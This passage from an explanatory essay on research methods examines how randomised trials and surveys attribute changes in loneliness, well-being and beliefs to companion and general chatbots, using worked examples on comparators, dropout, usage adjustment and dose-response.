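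In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) reported what was, as far as they knew, the first causal test of whether companion chatbots reduce loneliness. In one of their studies, 314 people talked to a chatbot built on GPT-4 for 15 minutes a day for a week, while 362 people in a control group only answered questions about their loneliness. Loneliness fell over the week in both groups. In the control group, it fell by about 1.4 points a day on a 100-point scale, or more than 8 points between the first day and the seventh.

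Without the control group, the chatbot would have appeared to cause that decline. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that scores may have fallen because participants found the daily check-ins caring. Initial elevation could also explain some of the decline. The trial did find an effect beyond this shared decline, since the chatbot group's scores after each conversation were about 5.5 points lower than the control group's.

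### How the comparator changes the verdict

A waiting list is an easy comparison to beat. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025) reports a trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot developed at Dartmouth College. The researchers recruited 210 adults who had depression or anxiety or were at high risk of an eating disorder, and randomly assigned 106 to use Therabot for four weeks and 104 to a waiting list. According to The Mental Elf's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, scores on a 27-point depression questionnaire fell by an average of 6.13 points in the Therabot group and 2.63 points in the waiting-list group.

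The estimated effect is therefore 3.50 points, and about 43% of the improvement among Therabot users would have happened anyway. But Therabot users also got daily reminders, and they spent an average of six hours typing about their troubles. Staff read the chatbot's messages and stepped in 28 times, either for safety or to correct it. The trial is good evidence that getting the whole package is better than waiting for it. It doesn't show whether a workbook or a weekly phone call would have done as well. Heinz and colleagues call for a trial with an active control, a group that does something comparable.

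An earlier experiment by De Freitas and colleagues had several comparators. Participants spent 15 minutes talking to a chatbot, talking to another participant, using YouTube or doing nothing. The last column gives the chatbot's effect relative to each alternative, estimated by subtracting that group's change from the chatbot group's:

| Activity | Loneliness before | Loneliness after | Change | Chatbot's effect relative to it |
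|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talking to a chatbot | 33.51 | 26.75 | −6.76 | |
| Talking to a person | 38.40 | 31.29 | −7.11 | +0.35 |
| Using YouTube | 31.89 | 28.82 | −3.07 | −3.69 |
| Doing nothing | 41.19 | 46.10 | +4.91 | −11.67 |

The chatbot seems to reduce loneliness much more than doing nothing, but much of that gap arises because people who sat alone for 15 minutes got lonelier. It did about as well as a conversation with a stranger. The results don't establish that the chatbot did better than YouTube. The drop in loneliness was statistically significant after the chatbot and not after YouTube, but the groups had only 37 and 54 people and the difference between them was small.

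The human partner did much better in a longer trial. Li (2025), in *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*, studied 296 first-semester university students. For two weeks, each student texted every day with a randomly chosen fellow student, texted with a supportive chatbot called Sam, or wrote a brief journal entry (one sentence a day, according to UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*). Loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted each other and by about 2% in the other two groups, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

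Sam had no apparent effect on loneliness compared with the journal, and left students lonelier than a human partner would have. The trial had no group that did nothing, but the journal group probably comes close, because its students wrote only one sentence a day. Sam therefore probably did little to reduce loneliness.

The comparison with a human partner involves more than who wrote the messages. *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026) reports that the paired students first met briefly in person and that a third of them exchanged contact details at the end, so they were also getting a possible friend. This makes it hard to conclude that human messages relieve loneliness better than a chatbot's, but it hardly matters to a university choosing between a chatbot and a pairing scheme, because the scheme would offer the same chance of friendship. Most of the students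 were also not very lonely at the start, so the result may not hold for isolated people.

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to chat with Replika, a popular companion app, or to play word games such as Wordle, for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Like chatting, the games take time and involve words, but they provide no company. Among the 155 who finished, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or in social health, a measure of how people feel about their relationships and their place in a community. The Replika group reported a stronger desire for company and support on days 7 and 14, but not on day 21.

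This is weaker evidence of no effect than it may seem. With 78 and 77 people in the groups, Guingrich and Graziano's trial had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was about 0.45 standard deviations or larger. It would probably have missed an effect the size of the one De Freitas and colleagues found, which was 5.5 points, or about 0.2 standard deviations.

Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, studied a much larger sample of 2,302 people in the UK, all of whom used a chatbot. Most had a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o about their health, career or relationships, while the control group talked to it about hobbies and interests. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people in the advice groups said they had followed its advice.

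In the control group, 59.5% said the same, so talking about a personal problem instead of a hobby raised the share by about 16 percentage points. It had no detectable effect on well-being at that point. On a composite of ten questionnaires, where one unit is roughly a standard deviation, the advice groups scored 0.02 lower than the control group, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to +0.04. This interval is narrow enough to rule out all but a tiny average difference, so the result is much better evidence of no effect than that from the Replika trial.

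But the finding is a comparison between two kinds of conversation. Luettgau and colleagues also write that the conversations gave people a boost that faded within weeks. That claim rests on before-and-after scores, because everyone in the trial used a chatbot. If both kinds of conversation had helped people equally for three weeks, the difference between the groups would still have been zero.

A trial can answer both questions if it has enough groups. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ChatGPT or assessments alone. Comparing the ChatGPT group with the assessment-only group estimates the effect of using a general chatbot, beyond any effect of being studied. The difference between the two chatbot groups estimates how much the therapeutic design adds to that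 effect.

These trials differ in more than their comparators. Therabot's users had clinical symptoms, while most of Li's students did not, and the outcomes ranged from depression to social health. The trials also used different models, several of them now superseded. We therefore can't attribute every difference in their results to the comparator. Comparisons within a single trial are safer, because the researchers drew all the groups from the same pool and measured them in the same way.

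### Minutes later and months later

In the week-long trial by De Freitas and colleagues, chatbot users rated their loneliness just before and just after each conversation, averaging 36.6 before and 30.7 after. The control group scored about 5.5 points higher than the users did after chatting, or roughly 36. So just before a conversation, the users were about as lonely as people who had not used the chatbot. The average before conversations includes the first day, when no one had chatted yet, which probably raises it a little. Even so, there is little sign that the relief lasted until the next day.

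Li's trial shows a similar gap between mood and loneliness. UBC News reports that students were in a less negative mood after chatting with Sam than after writing in the journal, but after two weeks they were no less lonely than the journal group. Immediate measurements can also make a chatbot look more harmful than later ones do. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, people who had discussed a personal problem scored 0.09 lower on well-being than the control group straight after the conversation, perhaps because they had just spent 20 minutes thinking about the problem. This small difference was undetectable a few weeks later.

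Research on persuasion shows how attributing a change to a chatbot becomes harder over time. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate their agreement with a statement about UK policy from 0 to 100. They then randomly assigned each person to talk with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them, or to chat with ChatGPT about a neutral topic. The persuasive conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. Five to ten months later, the researchers asked people to rate the statements again. Among those who did, the AI's effect compared with the neutral chat had fallen from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

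The immediate effect is easy to attribute to the chatbot. Hardly anything else can change someone's view of a policy in 14 minutes, and the neutral chat controls for the effects of talking to a chatbot and answering the question twice. The effect is also large compared with the uncertainty in the estimate.

Random assignment still works ten months later, because news and arguments with friends should affect both groups alike. But they add noise, and the effect is now much smaller. Measuring an effect of 1.9 points with the same relative precision as one of 12.9 points takes about 46 times as many people (12.9 / 1.9, squared), because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size. The 95% interval for the later effect ran from 0.4 to 3.3 points, so anywhere from almost none to about a quarter of the AI's original effect may have lasted.

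Only 2,782 of the 4,055 people in these experiments rated the statements again. Hackenburg and colleagues found that people who had talked to an AI were as likely to return as people who had talked to a human, and that the AI's advantage over the humans remained after adjusting for dropout. This makes it reasonable to attribute a small lasting change to the AI.

Measuring a chatbot's effect on loneliness over a year would be harder still, because loneliness depends on nearly everything that happens to a person, whereas a policy question concerns one narrow belief. A long trial would also have to keep the control group away from chatbots for months while their friends and colleagues used them. Some of the control group would start using one anyway, and some people in the chatbot group would stop. The two groups' experiences would become more alike, so the difference between their results would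 understate the effect of actually using the chatbot.

### People who leave the trial

Random assignment makes the groups comparable at the start of a trial, but they may stop being comparable if people drop out for reasons related to the outcome. In the week-long trial by De Freitas and colleagues, 23% of the chatbot group and 14% of the control group dropped out, probably because chatting took about 20 minutes a day and the control task took less than two. The main analysis included only people who completed all seven days.

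Suppose the chatbot had no effect, and both groups would have averaged 40 if everyone had stayed. Suppose also that the people who left the control group were typical of it, but that the chats dispirited some of the loneliest users, so that those who left the chatbot group would have averaged 58. The remaining 77% of the chatbot group would then average:

(40 − 0.23 × 58) / 0.77 = 34.6

The control group would still average 40, so a useless chatbot would seem to have reduced loneliness by 5.4 points, nearly the whole difference the trial found.

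There is no evidence that this happened, and De Freitas and colleagues checked for it. They got similar results when they matched people in the two groups on demographics, and again when they included those who had dropped out. Including the dropouts is the better check, because age and gender are little guide to who found the chats dispiriting, but it can't recover the answers people would have given after they left. They also note that dropout does not affect the before-and-after difference within the chatbot group. That may be so, but relying on that difference means giving up the randomised comparison between the groups.

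The best remedy for dropout is to keep measuring everyone, including people who have stopped using the chatbot. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, about 95% of participants returned for the follow-up, with no sign that the rate differed between groups. The Therabot trial lost only 7 of 210 people. In the Replika trial, 12 people left the chatbot group and 16 left the word-game group. These similar numbers are reassuring, but people may have left the two groups for different reasons.

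### Knowing that it is a chatbot

People in these trials usually know which group they are in, and they have opinions about AI. *Expectancy* is the effect of participants' expectations on what they feel or report. Someone who thinks a chatbot will cheer her up may feel better because she hopes to, or may say she feels better because she thinks the researchers want to hear it. People on a waiting list know they are missing out, and their disappointment could make the chatbot look better than it is.

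De Freitas and colleagues asked a separate group in the week-long study, who had never spoken to the chatbot, to imagine using it and predict how lonely they would feel before and after each conversation. They predicted an average drop of 4.4 points, about three-quarters of the 5.9 points that actual users reported. Users could therefore have reported much of their improvement just because they expected it, but the comparison doesn't show that expectancy was the cause, since the predictions may simply have been accurate.

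In the earlier 15-minute experiment, the researchers tried to vary what participants believed while keeping the chatbot the same, by telling some of them it was a human. Only 37% of those participants believed it, and the researchers left the rest out of the analysis. Loneliness fell by 9.9 points among the believers, compared with 6.8 among people who knew they were talking to a chatbot. But the believers were not randomly selected. They may have been more trusting or had better conversations, and either could explain the larger drop.

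Researchers can blind participants when every group uses a chatbot, but not when one group plays Wordle instead. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention* describes a double-blind trial of two versions of the Woebot app, one with generative AI and one with scripted rules.

How much expectancy matters depends on the question. If hoping the app will help makes people less lonely, and people who download it outside the trial have the same hope, that effect is part of what the app does for them. If participants report less loneliness only to be polite to the researchers, their loneliness hasn't changed. Follow-ups long after the conversation and measures that don't rely on self-report help distinguish these cases. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that politeness is unlikely to explain an attitude change that is still there months later.

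### Which people the chatbot affected

In the invented trial above, the chatbot made Cal lonelier, but none of the six possible trials would reveal this.

To look for harms that an average might not show, Luettgau and colleagues counted the people who got reliably worse on short questionnaires about depression and anxiety, or who crossed the threshold for likely illness. About 6–8% did in every group, whether they had discussed a personal problem or a hobby.

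Suppose the true rate of deterioration is exactly 7% in both groups. The same 7% of people might have deteriorated whichever conversation they had, in which case the choice of topic harmed nobody. Or the advice might have made 7% of people worse who would have been fine talking about hobbies, while sparing a different 7% who would have got worse. The trial would produce the same numbers either way. We can conclude from equal rates that harms and benefits balanced, and that the advice harmed at most 7% of people in this way, but we can't tell whether it harmed anyone.

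Researchers can estimate effects in subgroups to see whether an average result holds for different kinds of people. Hackenburg and colleagues split their participants into 49 overlapping groups by characteristics such as age, politics and personality, and the AI was significantly more persuasive than the humans in 45 of them. This makes it less likely that the overall result came from a few unusual kinds of people. But each of the 49 results is still an average, and each subgroup could include people who responded differently from that average.

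### Harms too rare for a trial to find

Suppose that using a chatbot for some period raises the risk of a psychotic episode from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. In a trial with n people per group, we would expect 0.0001 × n cases in the control group and 0.0002 × n in the chatbot group, a difference of 0.0001 × n cases.

Counts of rare events vary by chance, with a variance about equal to the expected count. The variance of the difference between the groups is the sum of the two, or 0.0003 × n, and its standard deviation is √(0.0003 × n). For a statistically significant result at the usual 5% level, the observed difference has to exceed 1.96 standard deviations. For a trial to have an 80% chance of getting such a result, the expected difference has to be another 0.84 standard deviations above that, which makes 2.8 in total:

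0.0001 × n = 2.8 × √(0.0003 × n)

n = 2.8² × 0.0003 / 0.0001² = 235,200

That is about 235,000 people in each group, or 470,000 altogether. Even then, the researchers would expect only about 24 cases in one group and 47 in the other, and they would have to find and diagnose every one.

Therabot's trial had 106 users. An extra risk of one psychotic episode per 10,000 users would have caused an average of 0.01 extra cases among them, so a report of no psychotic episodes would be almost no evidence against such a risk. Among 800 million users, the same risk would cause 80,000 extra cases. A trial can therefore show that a chatbot is good for people on average but miss a harm that affects tens of thousands of them.

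Choosing people at higher risk would make a trial much smaller. If their risk of psychosis rose from 1% to 2%, about 2,300 people per group would be enough. But the researchers would be giving half of these high-risk people something they suspected of making psychosis more likely. Deliberately exposing people to a suspected harm is unethical, especially with no prospect of benefit to them. Researchers can ethically test whether cutting down helps, for example by offering support to some heavy users, though the effect of stopping may differ from the effect of starting.

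Trials usually test a safer kind of use than the one that worries people. Luettgau and colleagues recruited members of the general public for a single structured conversation each, partly for ethical and safety reasons. They also built a filter that checked every message from GPT-4o and replaced any it judged harmful. Without it, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have received at least one potentially harmful message. The filter was the right decision, but the trial therefore estimated the effects of GPT-4o without those messages.

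## Trials that vary the chatbot, and the problem of how much people use it

Some trials give everyone a chatbot and randomly assign the version. They suit a company that already has millions of users and wants to know whether to give its chatbot a warmer voice. These trials can show what difference the voice makes, but not how using a chatbot affects people, because there is no group without one. And if participants can chat for as long as they like, the trial randomises the version but not the amount of use.

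### Four weeks with ChatGPT

The best-known example is the four-week trial that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran together. Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues reported it in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, which they first posted in March 2025 and later revised. They randomly assigned 981 people to nine conditions, which combined three ways of talking to ChatGPT (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) with three types of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). They measured loneliness, time spent with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it. OpenAI says the trial was pre-registered and designed to give insight into the causal effects of product features and types of use.

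Loneliness fell slightly across the conditions. Every participant was using ChatGPT, so there was no group of non-users to compare them with. Fang and colleagues said that the holidays or the time of year could explain the decrease. Regression to the mean and repeated questioning could also have contributed.

People who used ChatGPT more were lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable at the end of the trial than lighter users. However, the trial did not assign how much people used it. Participants averaged only about 5.3 minutes a day, and those who spent longer chose to. Fortune (2025) opened its report by suggesting that ChatGPT "might be making its most loyal users lonelier". According to MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI Study Finds Links Between ChatGPT Use and Loneliness*, Fang said the researchers were wary of people concluding that more use necessarily does harm.

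In their March analysis, Fang and colleagues predicted each person's score at week four from the person's starting score and other factors, so they compared heavy and light users who had begun with similar scores. This removes much but not all of the reverse causation.

One reason is measurement error. Suppose that heavy users average 45 on a loneliness scale and light users average 35, and that the scale has a retest reliability of 0.85 within each group. Take one person from each group, both of whom score 50 at the start. By the correction for regression to the mean, we should expect these scores on the retest:

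heavy user: 0.85 × 50 + 0.15 × 45 = 49.25

light user: 0.85 × 50 + 0.15 × 35 = 47.75

The heavy user should end up 1.5 points lonelier even if the chatbot does nothing, because the users already differed at the start despite their equal scores.

It might seem better to analyse the change in each person's score instead of her final score. If the analysis still includes the starting score, this makes no difference to the estimate for usage. Write Y₁ and Y₂ for the first and last scores and U for minutes of use:

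Y₂ = a + b × Y₁ + c × U

Y₂ − Y₁ = a + (b − 1) × Y₁ + c × U

The coefficient on usage is c in both versions, and neither accounts for events during the trial. If a participant's relationship ends in the second week, she may become lonelier and also spend her evenings with ChatGPT, and her starting score won't reflect the breakup.

### Holding usage constant

The two versions of the paper report different results for the assigned conditions. The March version reported benefits of voice over text in an analysis that held usage time constant. In a companion paper on the same trial, Phang and colleagues likewise write that voice was associated with better well-being "when controlling for usage duration". The revised abstract reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions, but still reports worse outcomes among heavier users.

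Holding usage constant can make a condition appear to have an effect when it has none, because the assigned condition changed how much people used ChatGPT. People assigned to text used it for an average of 4.35 minutes a day, and people assigned to the two voices used it for 5.56 and 6.16 minutes, which is 28% and 42% longer. Adjusting for something that participants brought with them to the trial, such as their age, doesn't have this problem and is often a sensible precaution.

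To see how, suppose that voice has no effect at all on loneliness. Half of the people in each group have a bad month, which makes them lonelier and also makes them chat for longer. Voice adds three minutes a day for everybody:

| | Text | Voice |
|---|---|---|
| People having an ordinary month | 3 minutes, loneliness 30 | 6 minutes, loneliness 30 |
| People having a bad month | 6 minutes, loneliness 50 | 9 minutes, loneliness 50 |
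| Group average | 4.5 minutes, loneliness 40 | 7.5 minutes, loneliness 40 |

The groups have the same average loneliness, which is the right answer. If we hold usage constant by comparing only the people who chatted for six minutes, the text users score 50 and the voice users score 30, so voice appears to reduce loneliness by 20 points. But these text users were having a bad month, while the voice users were having an ordinary one. Random assignment had made the groups comparable, and adjusting for usage made them different again.

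The usual statistical adjustment does the same thing to everyone at once. If the relation between minutes and loneliness is a straight line with the same slope in both groups, then:

adjusted difference = raw difference − slope × extra minutes

Within each group in the table, loneliness is 20/3 points higher for each additional minute, so the adjusted difference is 0 − (20/3) × 3 = −20.

Adjustment can also hide a real effect. Suppose instead that each minute of chatting makes people one point lonelier, and that voice affects loneliness only by keeping them talking three minutes longer. Voice then makes people three points lonelier. The adjusted difference is 3 − 1 × 3, which is zero, because adjusting for minutes removes the only way voice does harm. A company that relied on this result would turn voice on and make its users lonelier.

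In the actual trial, people with voice used ChatGPT more, and heavier users did worse. By the formula, holding usage constant therefore shifts the comparison in favour of voice. The March text reported a benefit in the same direction, but this doesn't prove that the benefit was an artefact. Voice might really help people who talk for a given time, but lose that advantage by getting them to talk for longer. We would need to know how much of the link between usage and loneliness is causal to tell a real benefit from an artefact, and this trial didn't randomise usage.

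The same data can therefore show a benefit at equal usage and no detectable difference overall. For a company deciding whether to offer voice, the right comparison is between whole groups, since its users will also choose how long to talk. Finding no significant difference there doesn't show that the versions were exactly equal, because a small effect could easily have gone unnoticed. With about 327 people for each way of talking, a simple comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.22 standard deviations, and adjusting for starting scores would improve on that.

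### Estimating the effect of a minute

Random assignment can sometimes show the effect of usage even when people choose how much to use the chatbot. The method is called *instrumental variables*. An instrument is something that changes usage but has no other connection with the outcome.

Suppose researchers pick half of a chatbot's users at random and send them a daily reminder to chat. The people who get reminders average 10 minutes a day and end with a loneliness score of 42. The others average 6 minutes and end with 40. If the reminders affect loneliness only by getting people to chat, the extra four minutes must have caused the extra two points:

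effect per minute = difference in outcome / difference in minutes

(42 − 40) / (10 − 6) = 0.5 points per daily minute

The calculation compares everyone who got a reminder, including those who ignored it, with everyone who didn't. Because it doesn't compare heavy users with light ones, it doesn't matter if lonely people still chat more than others within each group. The result is an average for the people whose usage the reminders changed, so it may not hold for someone who would have chatted for three hours a day anyway.

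The crucial assumption, which statisticians call the *exclusion restriction*, is that the instrument affects the outcome only through chatbot use. Even reminders could violate this assumption. De Freitas and colleagues suspected that participants found daily check-ins caring, and a reminder might also seem caring to someone who ignores the chatbot.

In the trial by Fang and colleagues, the assigned version looks like a ready-made instrument. It was random, and it changed the number of minutes. But a voice may comfort people, or unsettle them, in ways that have nothing to do with how long they listen to it. Any such direct effect ends up in the estimate:

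ratio = effect per minute + direct effect / difference in minutes

Users of one voice averaged 6.16 minutes, 1.81 more than the text users. Suppose that each minute makes people 0.5 points lonelier, while hearing a voice makes them 2 points less lonely however long they talk. The voice group would end up 2 − 0.5 × 1.81, or about 1.1 points, less lonely than the text group. The ratio of the difference in loneliness to the difference in minutes would be −1.1 / 1.81, or about −0.6. A researcher who trusted that ratio would report that each minute reduces loneliness by about 0.6 points, when it increases loneliness by 0.5.

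Dividing by the small difference in minutes makes this worse. A chance difference of one point between the groups would become 0.55 points per minute, and extrapolating that to half an hour of chatting a day would give an error of more than 16 points.

Comparing the two voices partly tests whether they affected users only by adding minutes of use. If so, the voice that added 1.81 minutes should have had about one and a half times the effect of the voice that added 1.21. A ratio far from that would show that something else mattered too. Even a close match would support the explanation without proving it, because the direct effects of the two voices might happen to be in the same proportion. If neither voice showed an effect, the extra minutes could still be harmful, because comfort from the voice could cancel out the harm.

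The simplest solution is to assign the amount of use. PsyPost's *Limiting social media to one hour a day reduces loneliness* describes a trial in which researchers asked some distressed young people to cut their social media use to an hour a day for three weeks, while a control group carried on much as before. Loneliness fell in the group that cut down and hardly changed in the control group. Participants knew what they had been asked to do, so expectancy may explain part of the difference, and social media may not affect people as chatbots do. But this design at least rules out the possibility that loneliness caused the heavier use.

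### Turning warmth up and down

Researchers can also fix the schedule of conversations and vary the chatbot's manner in measured steps. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues did this in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) with 2,028 UK adults, who had a 5- to 10-minute conversation every weekday for four weeks.

They varied how *relationship-seeking* the chatbot was. A relationship-seeking chatbot jokes, claims to have feelings and experiences, confides in the user and shows an interest in her. The researchers produced this behaviour by altering the numbers that the model, Llama-3.1-70B, uses to represent text internally. They did not rely on written instructions because users can sometimes persuade a chatbot to ignore them. They trained a *steering vector*, a set of numbers that shifts those representations towards relationship-seeking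 replies, and added it at five different strengths, called λ. At λ = 1 the model was at its warmest, at λ = 0 it behaved as usual, and at λ = −1 it was cold and formal. In a separate study of 297 people, ratings of how relationship-seeking the model seemed rose linearly with λ, and its replies stayed almost as coherent.

The main comparisons set everyone with a positive λ against everyone with a negative one. The first four outcomes below are on scales from 0 to 100, and the last two are in standard deviations:

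| Outcome | Effect of a relationship-seeking chatbot, compared with a relationship-avoiding one |
|---|---|
| Sadness when conversations ended ("separation distress") | +6.04 |
| Feeling understood by the chatbot | +10.34 |
| Relying on the chatbot | +2.71 |
| Intending to seek AI companionship in future | +5.83 |
| Emotional health | 0.00 (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05) |
| Social health | +0.04 (95% interval −0.02 to 0.10) |

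Because the researchers randomised λ, we can attribute these differences to the chatbot's manner. People in the two groups had the same number of sessions, so the results don't depend on who chose to use the chatbot more often. The narrow intervals in the last two rows rule out all but a very small difference in emotional health, which combines depression, anxiety and general well-being, and in social health, which combines loneliness and social connection.

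In the first session, people rated the warm chatbot 11 points more engaging than the cold one, but by the twentieth session the difference was only 4 points. Separation distress, however, rose over the month in every group, and slightly faster with warmer models. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as people coming to want the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern that also occurs in addiction.

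The same pattern appeared in 23% of individual participants, who wanted the chatbot more and liked it less as the weeks went by. That figure means little by itself, because if ratings had drifted at random, about a quarter of people would have landed in each of the four combinations of rising or falling wanting and liking. The difference between the randomised groups is more informative. Giving people a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one produced about one additional case for every 23 people.

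### What a dose-response curve adds

Signs of attachment (separation distress, engagement and the wish for future AI companionship) were all highest at λ = 0.5 and lower at the warmer setting of λ = 1, perhaps because a chatbot that claims a rich emotional life puts people off.

A *dose-response* relation, in which the outcome varies with the amount of exposure, is a traditional reason to suspect that an exposure is a cause. It is much weaker evidence when people choose their own dose. If the loneliest people chat the most, and slightly lonely people chat a bit more than average, loneliness will rise smoothly with minutes of use even if the chatbot has no effect. The link between usage and loneliness in the trial by Fang and colleagues could have arisen this way. Kirk and colleagues assigned each person's dose at random, so differences between points on their dose-response curve are effects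 of the chatbot's manner, apart from sampling error.

The curve's exact shape is less certain because the study tested only five strengths, so the true peak could lie somewhat to either side of 0.5. The shape still matters, because comparing warm models with cold ones can miss it. At the end of the study, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. Warm and cold models had similar goodbye rates on average, but only because the coldest model also had a high rate. People probably had different reasons for saying goodbye to the coldest model, since 15.8% of those who did felt worse afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for the other models.

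The curve also helps apply the results to real products. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and estimated that the median model from 2025 was about as relationship-seeking as theirs at λ = 0.28. A developer choosing how warm to make its next model is therefore probably choosing among positive values of λ. The 6-point difference in separation distress is between positive and negative values, so the developer can't use it to estimate how much a small change would matter.

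Fixing the schedule also limited what the trial could measure. Outside a trial, a warmer chatbot might get people to talk for two hours instead of ten minutes, and the longer conversations might harm or help them. Kirk and colleagues' design excludes most of that effect. It gives a cleaner estimate of what warmth does within a short daily conversation, but releasing a warmer chatbot to the public could have a larger or different effect.

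### Repeated exposure

The randomised comparisons only set one chatbot against another, so none of these results shows what four weeks with a chatbot does to people, compared with four weeks without one. Kirk and colleagues say in their abstract that four weeks of AI use had no discernible benefit for psychosocial health, which goes further than those comparisons can support.

Kirk and colleagues ran a second trial to get closer to the broader question. In it, 1,506 people talked to the chatbot once and answered questions again a month later. Participants in both trials came from the same pool, but they were not randomly assigned to one trial or the other. People willing to commit to 21 sessions may differ from those who sign up for two, perhaps in how much free time they have or how much they like chatbots. The four-week group also rated their moods every day, which might have affected them.

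After a month of daily conversations about politics, people had better emotional health than those who had talked to the chatbot once, by 0.09 standard deviations. (The paper gives an interval of 0.08 to 0.25, which is not centred on 0.09, so one of these numbers is probably a misprint.) After a month of conversations about personal and emotional matters, the difference was only 0.01. Discussing politics with an AI may be mildly good for people, but so small a difference could easily come from the kind of person who joined each trial.

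The evidence on conversation topic is better because topics were assigned at random. People who discussed emotional matters for a month ended with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations lower than people who discussed politics. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the emotional conversations were a missed opportunity and not directly harmful, since those people did no worse than people who had chatted once. But the comparison with people who had chatted once doesn't rest on random assignment.

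The same distinction applies to attachment. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month as after one conversation, but Kirk and colleagues say this comparison isn't causal. A safer way to use the second trial is to compare effects instead of levels. After a month of exposure, a warm chatbot raised people's intention to seek AI companionship by 5.83 points relative to a cold one. A month after a single conversation, the difference was 1.29 points and not statistically significant. Each number comes from a randomised comparison, so the contrast requires only that people in the two trials respond to warmth in a similar way, even if they weren't equally keen on AI companions to begin with.

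*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) also claims an effect of repeated exposure. The researchers asked 992 people to discuss relationship advice with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Some participants had a chatbot that remembered earlier sessions, some had one that knew their answers to an intake survey, and the rest had one with no personal information. How competent and useful participants found the chatbot, and how close they felt to it, depended less on personalisation than on what the paper calls "sustained exposure".

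Their trial can show that personalisation caused differences between the three groups, but it can't show what exposure caused, because everyone had five days of it. People also discussed a new topic each day and answered the same questions after every session, and either could have changed their ratings. Kirk and colleagues had some people talk to the chatbot once and others for a month, but didn't assign people to these groups at random. Randomising the number of conversations, and giving everyone the same questionnaires on the same days, would separate the effect of the conversations from the effects of time and repeated questioning.

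## Studies of users outside experiments

Most trials are short and avoid risky use, so much of the evidence on long or risky chatbot use comes from people who chose it for themselves. This includes the heavier users in the trial by Fang and colleagues, because the trial did not assign how long each person used the chatbot. Without random assignment, researchers need other ways to rule out alternative explanations, and some study designs rule out many more than others.

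### Surveys at a single time

A survey that asks people only once about their chatbot use and state of mind rules out the fewest alternative explanations. Buck and Maheux (2026), in *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, surveyed 1,003 Americans aged 18 to 25 in July 2025. They used a screening questionnaire about unusual experiences and the distress these caused to identify people at elevated risk of psychosis. Of the 846 who had used generative AI and gave usable answers, 241 were at elevated risk and 605 at low risk.

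Buck and Maheux also wrote 16 statements about delusion-like experiences involving AI. Between 13.3% and 30.7% of the elevated-risk group agreed with each one. Four of them, in paraphrase, were:

| Statement | Elevated risk | Low risk |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps me find out how people are spying on me | 13.3% | 3.3% |
| AI gives me facts about how others are trying to harm me | 17.0% | 3.1% |
| AI can reveal that I am special or powerful | 28.2% | 8.8% |
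| AI is basically an attempt by powerful people to control the world | 30.7% | 14.7% |

The 30.7% comes from the last statement, which is partly a political opinion and doesn't mention a conversation, so it doesn't show that almost a third of the group had delusional conversations. The screening questionnaire is also not a diagnosis. Still, the elevated-risk group agreed more often with each of the 16 statements, and 22.0% of them used AI several times a day, compared with 9.9% of the low-risk group.

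To see why such a correlation can't identify its own cause, imagine a survey of 1,000 people. Of 100 heavy chatbot users, 40 have symptoms. Of the other 900 people, 180 do. Heavy users are twice as likely to have symptoms (40% against 20%), and at least three histories could have produced exactly these numbers:

- **Causation.** Everyone started with a 20% chance of symptoms, and heavy use doubled it. The chatbot caused 20 of the 40 cases among heavy users.
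- **Reverse causation.** The 220 people with symptoms had them first. Heavy use then appealed to 40 of them (18%), but to only 60 of the 780 people without symptoms (8%).
- **A shared cause.** Social isolation raises the chance of symptoms from 10% to 60%, and the chatbot has no effect. Of the heavy users, 60% are isolated, compared with 20% of everyone else.

Buck and Maheux raise all three possibilities and say that their data can't distinguish between them. Their two questionnaires also overlap. Someone who already believes that people are spying on him may report this on the screening questionnaire and again when responding to a statement about AI. Some of the 0.40 correlation between the two scores could therefore arise even if users' chats had nothing to do with their suspicions.

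The same problem affects claims about loneliness. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), people with limited social networks who seek emotional support from AI companions have lower well-being. But people may look for support because they have few friends or already feel low.

### Asking the same people again

A *panel study* surveys the same people several times, so researchers can compare people with one another and also compare each person with herself. The two comparisons can point in opposite directions. Here are two invented users, with their monthly hours of chatbot use and their loneliness scores:

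| | March | July |
|---|---|---|
| Rosa | 10 hours, loneliness 60 | 14 hours, loneliness 58 |
| Tom | 2 hours, loneliness 30 | 6 hours, loneliness 28 |

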